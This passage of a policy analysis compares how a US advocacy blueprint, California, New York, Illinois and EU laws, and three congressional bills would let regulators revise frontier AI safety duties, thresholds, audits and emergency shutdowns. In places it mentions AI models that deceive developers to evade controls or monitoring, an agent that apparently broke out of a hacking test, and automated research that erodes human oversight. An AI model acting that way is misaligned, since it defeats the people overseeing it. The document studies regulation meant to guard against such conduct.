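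The rule also affects what developers choose to reveal. A company that demonstrates a better safeguard may face a stricter duty in the next cycle, which gives it a reason to keep the safeguard secret. But it may also welcome the stricter duty, because its competitors would have to catch up. Secrecy would help the company less if government examiners had access to its records.

"Adequate" still leaves open how much risk is too much. ARI describes its minimum standards as the ones that "define adequacy", so the word gives a regulator little help in deciding how strict those standards should be. ARI also refers to best practices that leading safety science supports. A regulator could look there for an answer, but the reference sets no level of risk. Congress could add a number, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe, but nobody can yet measure that probability well enough to enforce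 a limit on it. Without a number, the agency decides how much risk is too much, subject to the constitutional limits on how much Congress may leave to it.

The third paragraph of the model clause limits the agency in the other direction. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, but never let the public's margin of safety fall below the previous cycle's. For example, if a standard required staff to read every suspicious request for hacking help, and an automated filter later caught more of them, the agency could drop the human reading because protection would not fall. If the clause barred any less demanding "requirement" instead of less "protection", developers would have to keep paying staff for a redundant check. The word "protection" gives the agency more room, but it also lets the agency judge whether two different safeguards protect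 people equally well.

### Who gives evidence and who decides

ARI lists four inputs for each reset of the standards: developers' published commitments and research, technical analysis from CAISI, independent safety research, and the combined findings of government examinations.

For the duty to test cyber capability, developers might explain how they isolate their test networks. CAISI might report how many attempts a model needed to break into a test network. Academics might publish a way around a common safeguard that both developers and CAISI had trusted. Examiners might find that several companies had skipped the hardest exercises, a fact no company would volunteer. The regulator also learns from the examinations whether its last standards worked in practice.

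The model clause requires the agency to "consider" this evidence. If it required the agency to "adopt developers' practice" instead, the companies would in effect write the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to have real influence on the content of standards, because they have the deepest technical expertise, but it wants the government to write the standards. In the list of minimum conditions it published shortly before the blueprint, ARI reasoned that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made government-set standards their central request.

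A second separation is between examining whether a developer complies with its own framework and examining whether that framework is adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give a model ten attempts at a hacking exercise, and does so. It has complied, but if the federal standard calls for a thousand attempts, its framework is inadequate. California's SB 53 covers compliance but not adequacy.

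ARI would have government examiners check both compliance and adequacy at first. If a healthy market of independent verification organizations develops, ARI would let these private, government-accredited bodies take over much of the compliance work, because checking compliance means comparing a company's conduct with a fixed, published text. The government would permanently keep the job of judging adequacy, since that judgment helps decide what the next standards require. A statute that simply let the agency "delegate examinations" would not separate the two tasks, and a private firm could end up deciding how safe developers must be.

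The blueprint leaves open which agency would perform these functions. ARI says they could go to one body, such as the Commerce Department, or to several. If Congress divides them, the statute must also say whose view prevails when the bodies disagree, for example when the one that tests models thinks a standard is too weak and the one that writes standards does not.

### Dangers that outrun the cycle

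Even a short review cycle can be too slow. ARI's main worry here is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. It could speed up progress in every other area of risk and make standards outdated between reviews. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows.

ARI would therefore require each covered developer to file a confidential report every quarter. The report would include figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power the company devotes to autonomous research and the share of the AI's outputs that a person examines. The company would also have to report any material change in this automation within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted the scheme from the quarterly and current reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was still pressing for such disclosures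 in October, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

The statute would set the broad categories of disclosure and leave the measurements and filing deadlines to rulemaking. The agency could then presumably change the four-day deadline itself, which it could not do if the deadline were written into the statute.

The regulator gets information from these reports faster than it can act on it. It can use what it learns to tighten reporting duties, show that a developer has broken its own framework, or inform the next set of standards. But ARI describes no way to revise a standard ahead of schedule when a danger is serious but not yet imminent. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that Congress can authorize interim final rules, which an agency issues before taking public comments, and Congress could add that power here. If quarterly reports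 showed that AI agents had begun to design their own hacking tests, for instance, the agency could require closer human review within weeks.

ARI proposes emergency orders for imminent dangers. Senior federal officials, advised by technical staff, could halt a model's development, internal use or public release. They could also order specific safeguards or recall a model already in use. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on an expedited schedule. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

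Two other proposals differ on who must go to court. In November 2026, California's government published recommendations for a state shutdown power, which would need new legislation. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes orders that take effect immediately, leaving the developer to seek an injunction. Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts summarizes it, would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge first.

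| | ARI's blueprint | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can first stop the model? | Senior federal officials | State officials | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What danger justifies it? | Present or imminent severe harm | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, from a listed cause |
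| What if nobody goes to court? | The order lapses after 72 hours | The order stands until the imminent danger has passed | The model stays in use |

The last row shows who would be harmed by delay. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could keep running while a judge reviewed the case. Under California's recommendations, a developer that received a mistaken order would have to sue to get its model back quickly. ARI would let officials act first but require them to justify the order soon afterwards. Replacing "unless the agency asks a court to extend it" with "if the developer persuades a court to end it" would bring the model clause close to California's position.

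The length of the time limit also matters. An agency that issued a 72-hour order on a Friday evening would have until Monday evening to file its petition, which includes only one working day. With a 24-hour limit, officials would need to prepare the petition before issuing the order. With a 30-day limit, they could hold back a release for a month without showing a judge anything.

ARI also does not say how long an order could last while a court considers the government's request to extend it, only that the order would lapse after "a fixed period without a ruling". If that period were six months, officials could keep a model off the market for half a year by filing a petition within the first three days, as long as the court was too busy to rule sooner. ARI would let only officials in "named offices" issue orders, but it does not name the offices.

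Groups with very different views of regulation want written limits on these powers. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive branch can already penalize AI companies without a specific statute, clear thresholds or published reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants much more regulation, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria".

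Cato also fears that officials will use such powers against a company whose models they consider "too woke" or biased. ARI's phrase "severe harm" might not prevent this, because one of ARI's five areas is harmful manipulation, and an official could claim that a model's political answers are manipulating voters. Anthropic's numerical test and short list of causes make that claim harder to support, but they would also prevent the government from stopping a model that was about to cause $900 million in damage without injuring anyone.

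### When the power ends

ARI's scheme would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. In the later years, the government would review how well each part was working, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would examine each part before the scheme expired. An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to take back a power that an agency has used badly.

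An expiry date also changes what happens when Congress does nothing. Opponents could end the law by blocking its renewal, instead of having to pass a bill to repeal it. If the law expired, the five areas of risk that the regulator could never remove would disappear, along with the floor that it could never lower. State laws would soften the effect in some places. Under ARI's plan, state duties would remain law, and federal compliance would count as state compliance only where the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Once the federal duties expired, developers would have to meet the state duties directly.

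Congress could instead let only the delegation expire. If the last paragraph of the model clause made "the agency's power to revise standards" expire after nine years, the final standards would stay in force and only Congress could change them. Developers would keep testing for the attacks that had worried the agency at its last review.

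## What can regulators change under the AI laws already passed?

No frontier AI law passed so far gives an agency all the powers in that model clause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, comes closest. It can change which models the AI Act's strictest duties cover, and it oversees a code of practice that spells out those duties. California's agencies can make binding rules for AI auditors and for one way of reporting incidents, but they cannot set the safety standard developers must meet.

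Suppose that, after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, regulators wanted every large developer to isolate its hacking tests from the internet. California's legislature would have to pass a new law. The Commission, however, could argue that developers' existing duties require isolation, and could ask for a revision of the code to make that explicit.

### California's thresholds and definitions

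SB 1047 came closer than California's other frontier AI bills to giving an agency real updating power. From January 2027, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several of the state's administrative departments, would have issued regulations every year to update the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models. It would also have set binding requirements for developers' mandatory audits. The bill's drafts, collected in the legislative database LegiPlex, required a nine-member board with seats for industry, the open-source community and safety experts to approve regulations before they took effect.

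SB 1047 would have let an agency decide what the bill covered and how auditors check compliance. The central safety duty, to take reasonable care against critical harms, was set in the statute, and the agency could only have published guidance on how to meet it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message called for adaptability, although the bill provided for an annual update.

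A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that required transparency rather than regulatory control. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft still let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking. The enacted law does not include that power.

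SB 1047 would have let an agency update the bill's definitions itself. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology instead advises the legislature each year on changing them. Both bills called for definitions that reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards.

The statute limits the department's review to the three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, although the California Governor's Office (2025) said the department would recommend appropriate updates to "the law".

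The statute, as published by AGORA, also requires the department to consider certain criteria when it recommends a definition. These are whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three and tests of dangerous capabilities do badly, so the department will probably keep recommending a compute threshold.

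It also has to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier" of AI development. If the legislature raises the threshold as the frontier advances, the law will stop covering older models, including any that are still dangerous. Legislators partly anticipated this problem, acknowledging in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need additional legislation.

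### Incident reports in California

The July breach exposed a gap that the yearly review does not cover. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and most of the listed kinds involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If an agent broke into another company's systems during a hacking test without injuring anyone, the incident might not fit any category.

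According to CalMatters, advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold so that developers must report such hacks. But the definition of an incident is not among the three definitions that the Department of Technology reviews. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, cannot change that definition either.

The office's only rulemaking power is to designate federal reporting requirements as a substitute for the state's, and it must revoke the designation if the federal requirements stop being substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Suppose a federal agency gave developers 60 days to report an incident that California requires them to report within 15. Once the office revoked the designation, developers would have to meet the state deadline again. This is a small no-backsliding rule, like the one in the model clause. The office cannot raise protection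 above the level in the statute, because it has no power to shorten the 15 days.

Large developers have more freedom over another deadline. Every three months, they must send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing.

### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 has the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

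SB 813 originally delegated much more power. Early versions, tracked in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. The attorney general would have set minimum requirements for these bodies' plans to reduce risk. A developer sued over harm from a certified model would have had a defence against liability. A later draft softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

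By June 2026 the bill had dropped this scheme in favour of a state commission. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a seven-member body with seats for business, academia, civil society and workers, plus the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board. The commission would have published two sets of standards:

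- minimum compliance standards, for judging whether a system met the safety requirements of state law
- advanced safety standards, for judging whether it went well beyond them and reflected emerging best practice

Independent experts could have submitted their own advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. The commission would have reviewed all its standards at least once a year and revised them as technology and practice changed. This cycle resembles the one in the model clause, although under the bill, failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made anyone liable. AI safety groups supported this version and technology trade associations opposed it.

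The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include the commission or the two sets of standards. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verification organizations and develop procedures for suspending them. It must "regularly review" the criteria and revise them as appropriate, but the law does not define "regularly". Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

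Developers do not have to use this framework, which the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls voluntary and flexible. The agency can update who counts as a competent verifier, but it cannot require a developer to hire one or tell the developer what result to achieve.

The law could still influence developers through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system against a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. A developer might pay for an audit that no regulator had ordered to have this evidence. If the agency later identified a stricter standard, an audit against the old one might persuade a jury less.

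AB 1405 gives the agency firmer powers, but over auditors rather than developers. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency may adopt regulations to carry out the law, and registered auditors must follow any further professional standards it sets on independence, competence and conduct.

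Here the statute sets minimum requirements, and the agency can add to them. For example, an auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if, as the client's employee in the past 12 months, that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The agency could presumably extend that period to 24 months, but not cut it to six.

If the agency lengthened the waiting period, the change may not apply to accountants. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules, including any standards the agency adds, when they perform certain kinds of audit and follow their profession's own standards. Accounting firms could apparently keep following the professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private body that can revise that code.

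Part of ordinary auditors' duty can also change without agency action. They must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, so a new testing standard could change how they work as soon as the profession accepts it. These rules do not require frontier developers to commission an audit. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors were involved.

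### California's November 2026 proposal

In an order of September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend stronger laws within two months and told them to speed up the work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and he released it two days later.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a system that would reverse the choice legislators made in SB 53 by having the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards that developers must follow. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

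According to UA.News, the state would write the standards and private verification organizations would turn them into testing procedures. These organizations would carry out continuing assessments and send regulators their unredacted findings. If the state required developers to isolate hacking tests, for example, a verifier would decide how to check that the isolation worked. If a model escaped in a new way, the verifier could change its method without waiting for the state to rewrite the standard.

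Relying on private verifiers makes updating faster, but it gives private firms some control over how strict the standards are in practice. If developers chose their own verifiers, they could look for one with easy tests. According to CalMatters, the report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. It would also let the state revoke the licences of verifiers that lacked independence or expertise.

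One recommendation is that the Office of Emergency Services investigate after every emergency shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. The office would not have to wait for a scheduled review to act on what it learned. But guidance does not bind developers by itself, and a near miss that led to no shutdown order would not trigger the process.

The phrase "the state" leaves open whether the legislature would write the baseline standards into a statute or delegate the job of adopting and revising them to an agency. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, but Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any that pass.

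### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It is stricter than SB 53 on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, according to CSIS. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year.

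New York's office appears to have power to write regulations as well as reports. If so, New York, unlike California, has a permanent regulator that can refine developers' duties without a new statute. How much the office could change would depend on how broadly it, and then the courts, read that power. A rule on what an incident report must contain would fit easily within a law about disclosure. A rule that developers must isolate hacking tests would be much easier to challenge, because it would govern how companies run a test rather than what they publish about it.

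Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, puts the duty to undergo third-party evaluation in the statute itself, so no agency can remove it.

The value of that duty will depend on the standards evaluators apply. If they use only the developer's own framework, the developer controls the test. Using professional standards means the duty can become stricter as evaluation improves, but the bodies that write those standards will decide when.

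CSIS compared state bills and concluded that the heaviest regulatory approaches failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's bills suggest a similar pattern for powers to update developers' duties. SB 1047, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 and the earlier versions of SB 813 would each have given a public body rulemaking power, but none of those powers became law. The bills also changed in many other ways, so this does not show that legislators objected to delegation itself.

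### How the EU can change which models it covers

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring it under the strictest duties. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance when algorithms or hardware become more efficient.

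The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding measure that changes or supplements limited parts of an EU law. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts appointed by the member states. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
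3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

After the Commission adopts a delegated act changing the threshold, the EU's legislators can delay it by up to six months but can stop it only by objecting. If they do nothing, the new threshold becomes law, whereas California's old definition stays in place unless the legislature acts on a recommendation from the Department of Technology.

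Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. The Commission received it for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. ARI's blueprint would instead end the agency's power unless Congress voted to keep it.

The AI Act does not set a schedule for reviewing the threshold. The Commission "shall" act, but only "when necessary", so it would be hard to prove in court that the Commission had waited too long.

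The Commission can also correct the coverage one model at a time. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, using criteria that include its benchmark performance, level of autonomy and number of users. It can amend these criteria by delegated act too.

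### How the EU turns broad duties into measures

The Commission has less power over the duties themselves. Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four main tasks:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

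The Commission can use delegated acts to amend the annexes that list what developers must document, but not to add a fifth task. The annexes already cover how developers evaluate their largest models and what results they get. The Commission could therefore use this power to make a developer record how it isolated a hacking test, but not to make it isolate the test.

The broad wording reduces the need for amendments. Developers have to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty becomes more demanding as testing improves. But developers and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is.

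The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts drafted it in a process organized by the Commission's AI Office. Under its safety and security chapter, a company first writes a framework that sets out the levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, which must include cyberattacks and loss of control, and runs evaluations designed to draw out the model's full abilities. It compares the results with the levels it set, adds safeguards where necessary and decides whether to go ahead. It reports all this to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market.

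The code can go further than the statute. CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require third-party evaluations. Under the code, companies normally have to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

Revising the code takes less formal procedure than changing the threshold. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge. A revision needs no delegated act, so it does not face a three-month objection period in Parliament and the Council. But the code has less force, because companies choose whether to sign it. Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

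Signing the code has legal advantages. A company can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act's duties until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is available. The Commission has said that when it enforces the Act against signatories, it will focus on whether they keep to the code. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

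The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the law by other adequate means. Suppose a revised code required developers to cut hacking tests off from the internet. A company that refused would not automatically break the law, but it would have to convince the Commission that its own precautions were good enough. That would become harder as more competitors isolated their tests.

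### What harmonised standards would change

Harmonised standards would eventually replace the code. The Commission asks the European standards organizations to write a standard, and their technical committees draft it by consensus. If the Commission finds that the standard meets its request, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A developer that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not create this presumption.

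That gives developers more certainty, but the standards may be late. The standards organizations missed their 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems, a separate category under the AI Act. If suitable standards for general-purpose models are not ready, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which also create a presumption of compliance. Developers may depart from these too if they can justify an equivalent solution.

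If an outdated standard described a weak way of isolating hacking tests, a developer that followed it would still be presumed to comply until someone revised or withdrew it. The Commission would then find it harder to demand better isolation than if there were only the broad duty.

### How enforcement can update a duty

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

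These powers let the Commission update a duty in practice by applying it to a new case. If it decided that one company's poorly isolated tests breached the duty to reduce systemic risk, the decision would bind only that company, but other developers would learn from it how the Commission reads the duty and might change their own tests before being investigated.

A company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, and the judges may read the duty more narrowly than the Commission did. The Commission would also have a harder case before a model reached the market than after, and the July breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act refers to risks from development as well as use, but it mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

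### The laws compared

| Law or proposal | What can change | Who decides | How often | Does the change bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute thresholds and audit rules | Agency, with a board's approval | Yearly from 2027 | It would have |
| California SB 53: definitions | Which models and developers the law covers | Legislature, after a department's advice | Yearly advice, with the first due by January 2027 | Only if the legislature amends the law |
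| California SB 53: incident reports | Which federal requirements can replace the state's | Office of Emergency Services | No fixed interval | Yes, if they choose the federal route |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for verification organizations | Government Operations Agency | "Regularly", with the first criteria due by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Professional standards for auditors | Government Operations Agency | No fixed interval | No, it binds auditors |
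| California's November 2026 proposal | Baseline safety standards | "The state" | Not settled | Only if the legislature enacts it |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently, details of the act's duties | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports | Regulations would; reports would not |
| Illinois SB 315 | The duty to undergo third-party evaluation | Legislature | No fixed interval | Yes, once the legislature amends the law |
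| EU AI Act: threshold | Which models face the strictest duties | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary" | Yes |
| EU AI Act: code of practice | Measures for meeting the duties | AI Office organizes the review; companies choose whether to sign | "As appropriate" | Indirectly |
| EU AI Act: harmonised standards | Technical ways of meeting the duties | Standards organizations and the Commission | No fixed interval | No, but following them creates a presumption of compliance |

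Among the laws in force, the EU's comes closest to full delegation. The Commission can bind developers by changing the threshold, and it can enforce duties broad enough to cover new safety practices. The Act lacks the model clause's fixed review cycle and its rule against lowering protection. The Commission could raise the threshold so far that dangerous models escaped the strictest duties, unless Parliament or the Council objected within months.

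New York's office could become the nearest American equivalent if it has broad rulemaking power and uses it. California's November proposal would go further than either on the content of developers' duties, but only if the legislature let an agency revise the baseline standards. Unlike the EU's law, SB 1047 would have required its agency to reconsider the thresholds every year, even if it saw no need to change them.

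## What would the bills now before Congress let an agency change?

Three leading proposals in Congress would each give a federal agency more power over frontier developers than California's agencies now have. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, and found that all three share a basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. The bills differ on whether the regulator could also write binding safety standards, and therefore on how much it could later revise.

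The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They released an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, the text on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is older. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23. Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

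| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced December 3 | Introduced July 23, revision outlined November 19 |
| Must models meet a federal safety standard? | Yes, one that the government sets | They need approval before release | No |
| Who tests the models? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
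| How can the government stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary can block its release or issue an emergency order | The regulator can withhold approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
| What happens to stricter state laws? | They stay in force | They stay in force | They stay in force |

### Who would write the safety standard

Suppose the regulator wanted every large developer to isolate its hacking tests from the internet. SAFE offers the most direct route, because the government would set safety standards and could revise them. But it could require isolation only if its power covers how a company runs a test, and not just how safe the finished model must be. Government evaluators would also work inside the companies and test models before internal deployment or release, so they could see poor isolation without waiting for an incident report.

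MONITOR would let the regulator update safety duties through individual decisions. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release a model. The regulator could ask each applicant how it had isolated its tests, and refuse approval if the answer was poor. It might then ask the next applicant for more. This could be much faster than rewriting a regulation, but developers would find it harder to know their duties in advance. It would also be easier for an official who disliked a company to treat it unfairly, unless the statute specified the allowed grounds for refusal.

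Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. ARI complains that officials now act on unspecified criteria. A licensing law could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them, if it made them publish their criteria and give reasons for a refusal.

FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, developers above a certain size would publish their own safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. The largest would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization for ongoing assessment. Commerce could decide by regulation most of what incident reports must contain, so it could make developers explain how a test environment failed. But outside an emergency, it would have no standard it could use to order every developer to isolate its tests.

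Supporters see the lack of fixed standards as an advantage. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place would not work. He would rely on a competitive market of verifiers held accountable for real-world results. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a scientific reason for licensing private verifiers rather than paying CAISI to run the tests. It argues that adequate tests do not exist yet and that researchers will have to rebuild them each time models gain important new abilities. Licensing, it says, would bring money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small organizations and whatever access they can negotiate.

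That is a good reason to have many people develop tests, but a weaker reason for the government to set no standard. An agency can set the required level of safety and leave verifiers to find better ways to measure it, roughly as California's November proposal does.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, has also objected to private verification. It warned that the auditing in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same concern would apply to government evaluators working inside a company, as in SAFE.

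None of this guarantees that the regulator would keep its requirements current. Hashim and colleagues mention no fixed review cycle in any of the three proposals, although Jacobs says that SAFE is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities

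SAFE would also let CAISI regulate how quickly a company moves from one model to the next, whereas most safety standards apply to one model at a time. CAISI could require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. It could also require set levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development, and they call SAFE the first bill to directly address the pace of development.

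A limit on inputs would be the easier kind to apply, because a company could plan around it and an inspector could check it. CAISI might, for example, let a company use no more than a fifth of its computing power for AI agents that do research. Like a compute threshold, though, such a limit would miss progress that came from better algorithms.

A limit on capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but much harder to apply. Suppose a company's current model completes 40% of a set of hacking exercises, and the limit for its next model is 60%. The company cannot be sure of the score until it has trained the model. If it scores 80%, the dangerous capability already exists, and CAISI has to decide whether the company may keep the model, use it internally or train it further. The limit would also give the company a reason to test the model less thoroughly, since a weak test produces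 a lower score.

Under the quoted wording, the company specifies the bound. If CAISI could reject a bound that was too loose, it would have a strong power to update developers' duties. If it could only require developers to set a bound, each would choose its own, much as SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks.

The revised FRONTIER Act would address the same danger by adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The regulator would learn how far a company had automated its research, but the requirements would not themselves limit that automation.

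Hashim and colleagues consider timing SAFE's greatest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. If the regulator then took another 18 months to revise its first standards, the revision would arrive three years after enactment.

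Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to recruit evaluators and write standards before companies could comply. But reporting needs less preparation. A company can report an escaped model without waiting for a federal test of how dangerous models are, so Congress could start that duty within weeks. Emergency orders would only partly make up for the delay, because they respond to serious and immediate danger and do not set ordinary practice for the whole industry.

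### FRONTIER's compute threshold

The July text of FRONTIER requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue. Revenue and spending determine only which developers have heavier duties, such as the yearly audit. As FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out, the June draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue, so a well-funded company with nothing yet to sell could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the bill.

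The July text is criticized for letting Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it, though this rule has some merit. Raising the threshold would exempt companies that cross 10^26 operations only because computing has become cheap. The ban on lowering it would reassure smaller companies and universities that an agency could not bring them under the law without a vote in Congress.

But the rule would let Commerce adjust the compute threshold only to account for cheaper computing, not more efficient training. If better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model below the threshold, Commerce would have no power to lower it.

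This is nearly the reverse of the model clause's no-backsliding rule, because the agency could change the threshold only to cover fewer models. Congress could fix this by allowing changes in either direction if Commerce published its evidence. It could also keep the one-way threshold and add a power, like the European Commission's, to designate a particular model below it, which would cover an efficient and dangerous model without covering every small developer. The November changes that Lau and colleagues describe concern state laws, incident reports and automated research, not the threshold.

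### How each bill would stop a model

The July text of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer would get a quick hearing where the government would have to prove its case. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

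Under this design a model stays in use until the Secretary acts, whereas under MONITOR it stays off the market until the regulator approves it. This affects how quickly new safety knowledge can change what companies do. If researchers found a new way around a safeguard, MONITOR's regulator could demand a fix from the next applicant. A Secretary using FRONTIER's emergency power would first have to show that the weakness created an imminent catastrophic risk, and most weaknesses would not meet that test.

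Approval before release would not alone have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released. SAFE's testing would come earlier, before internal deployment, and FRONTIER's emergency power covers internal use, but neither would by itself secure the test environment.

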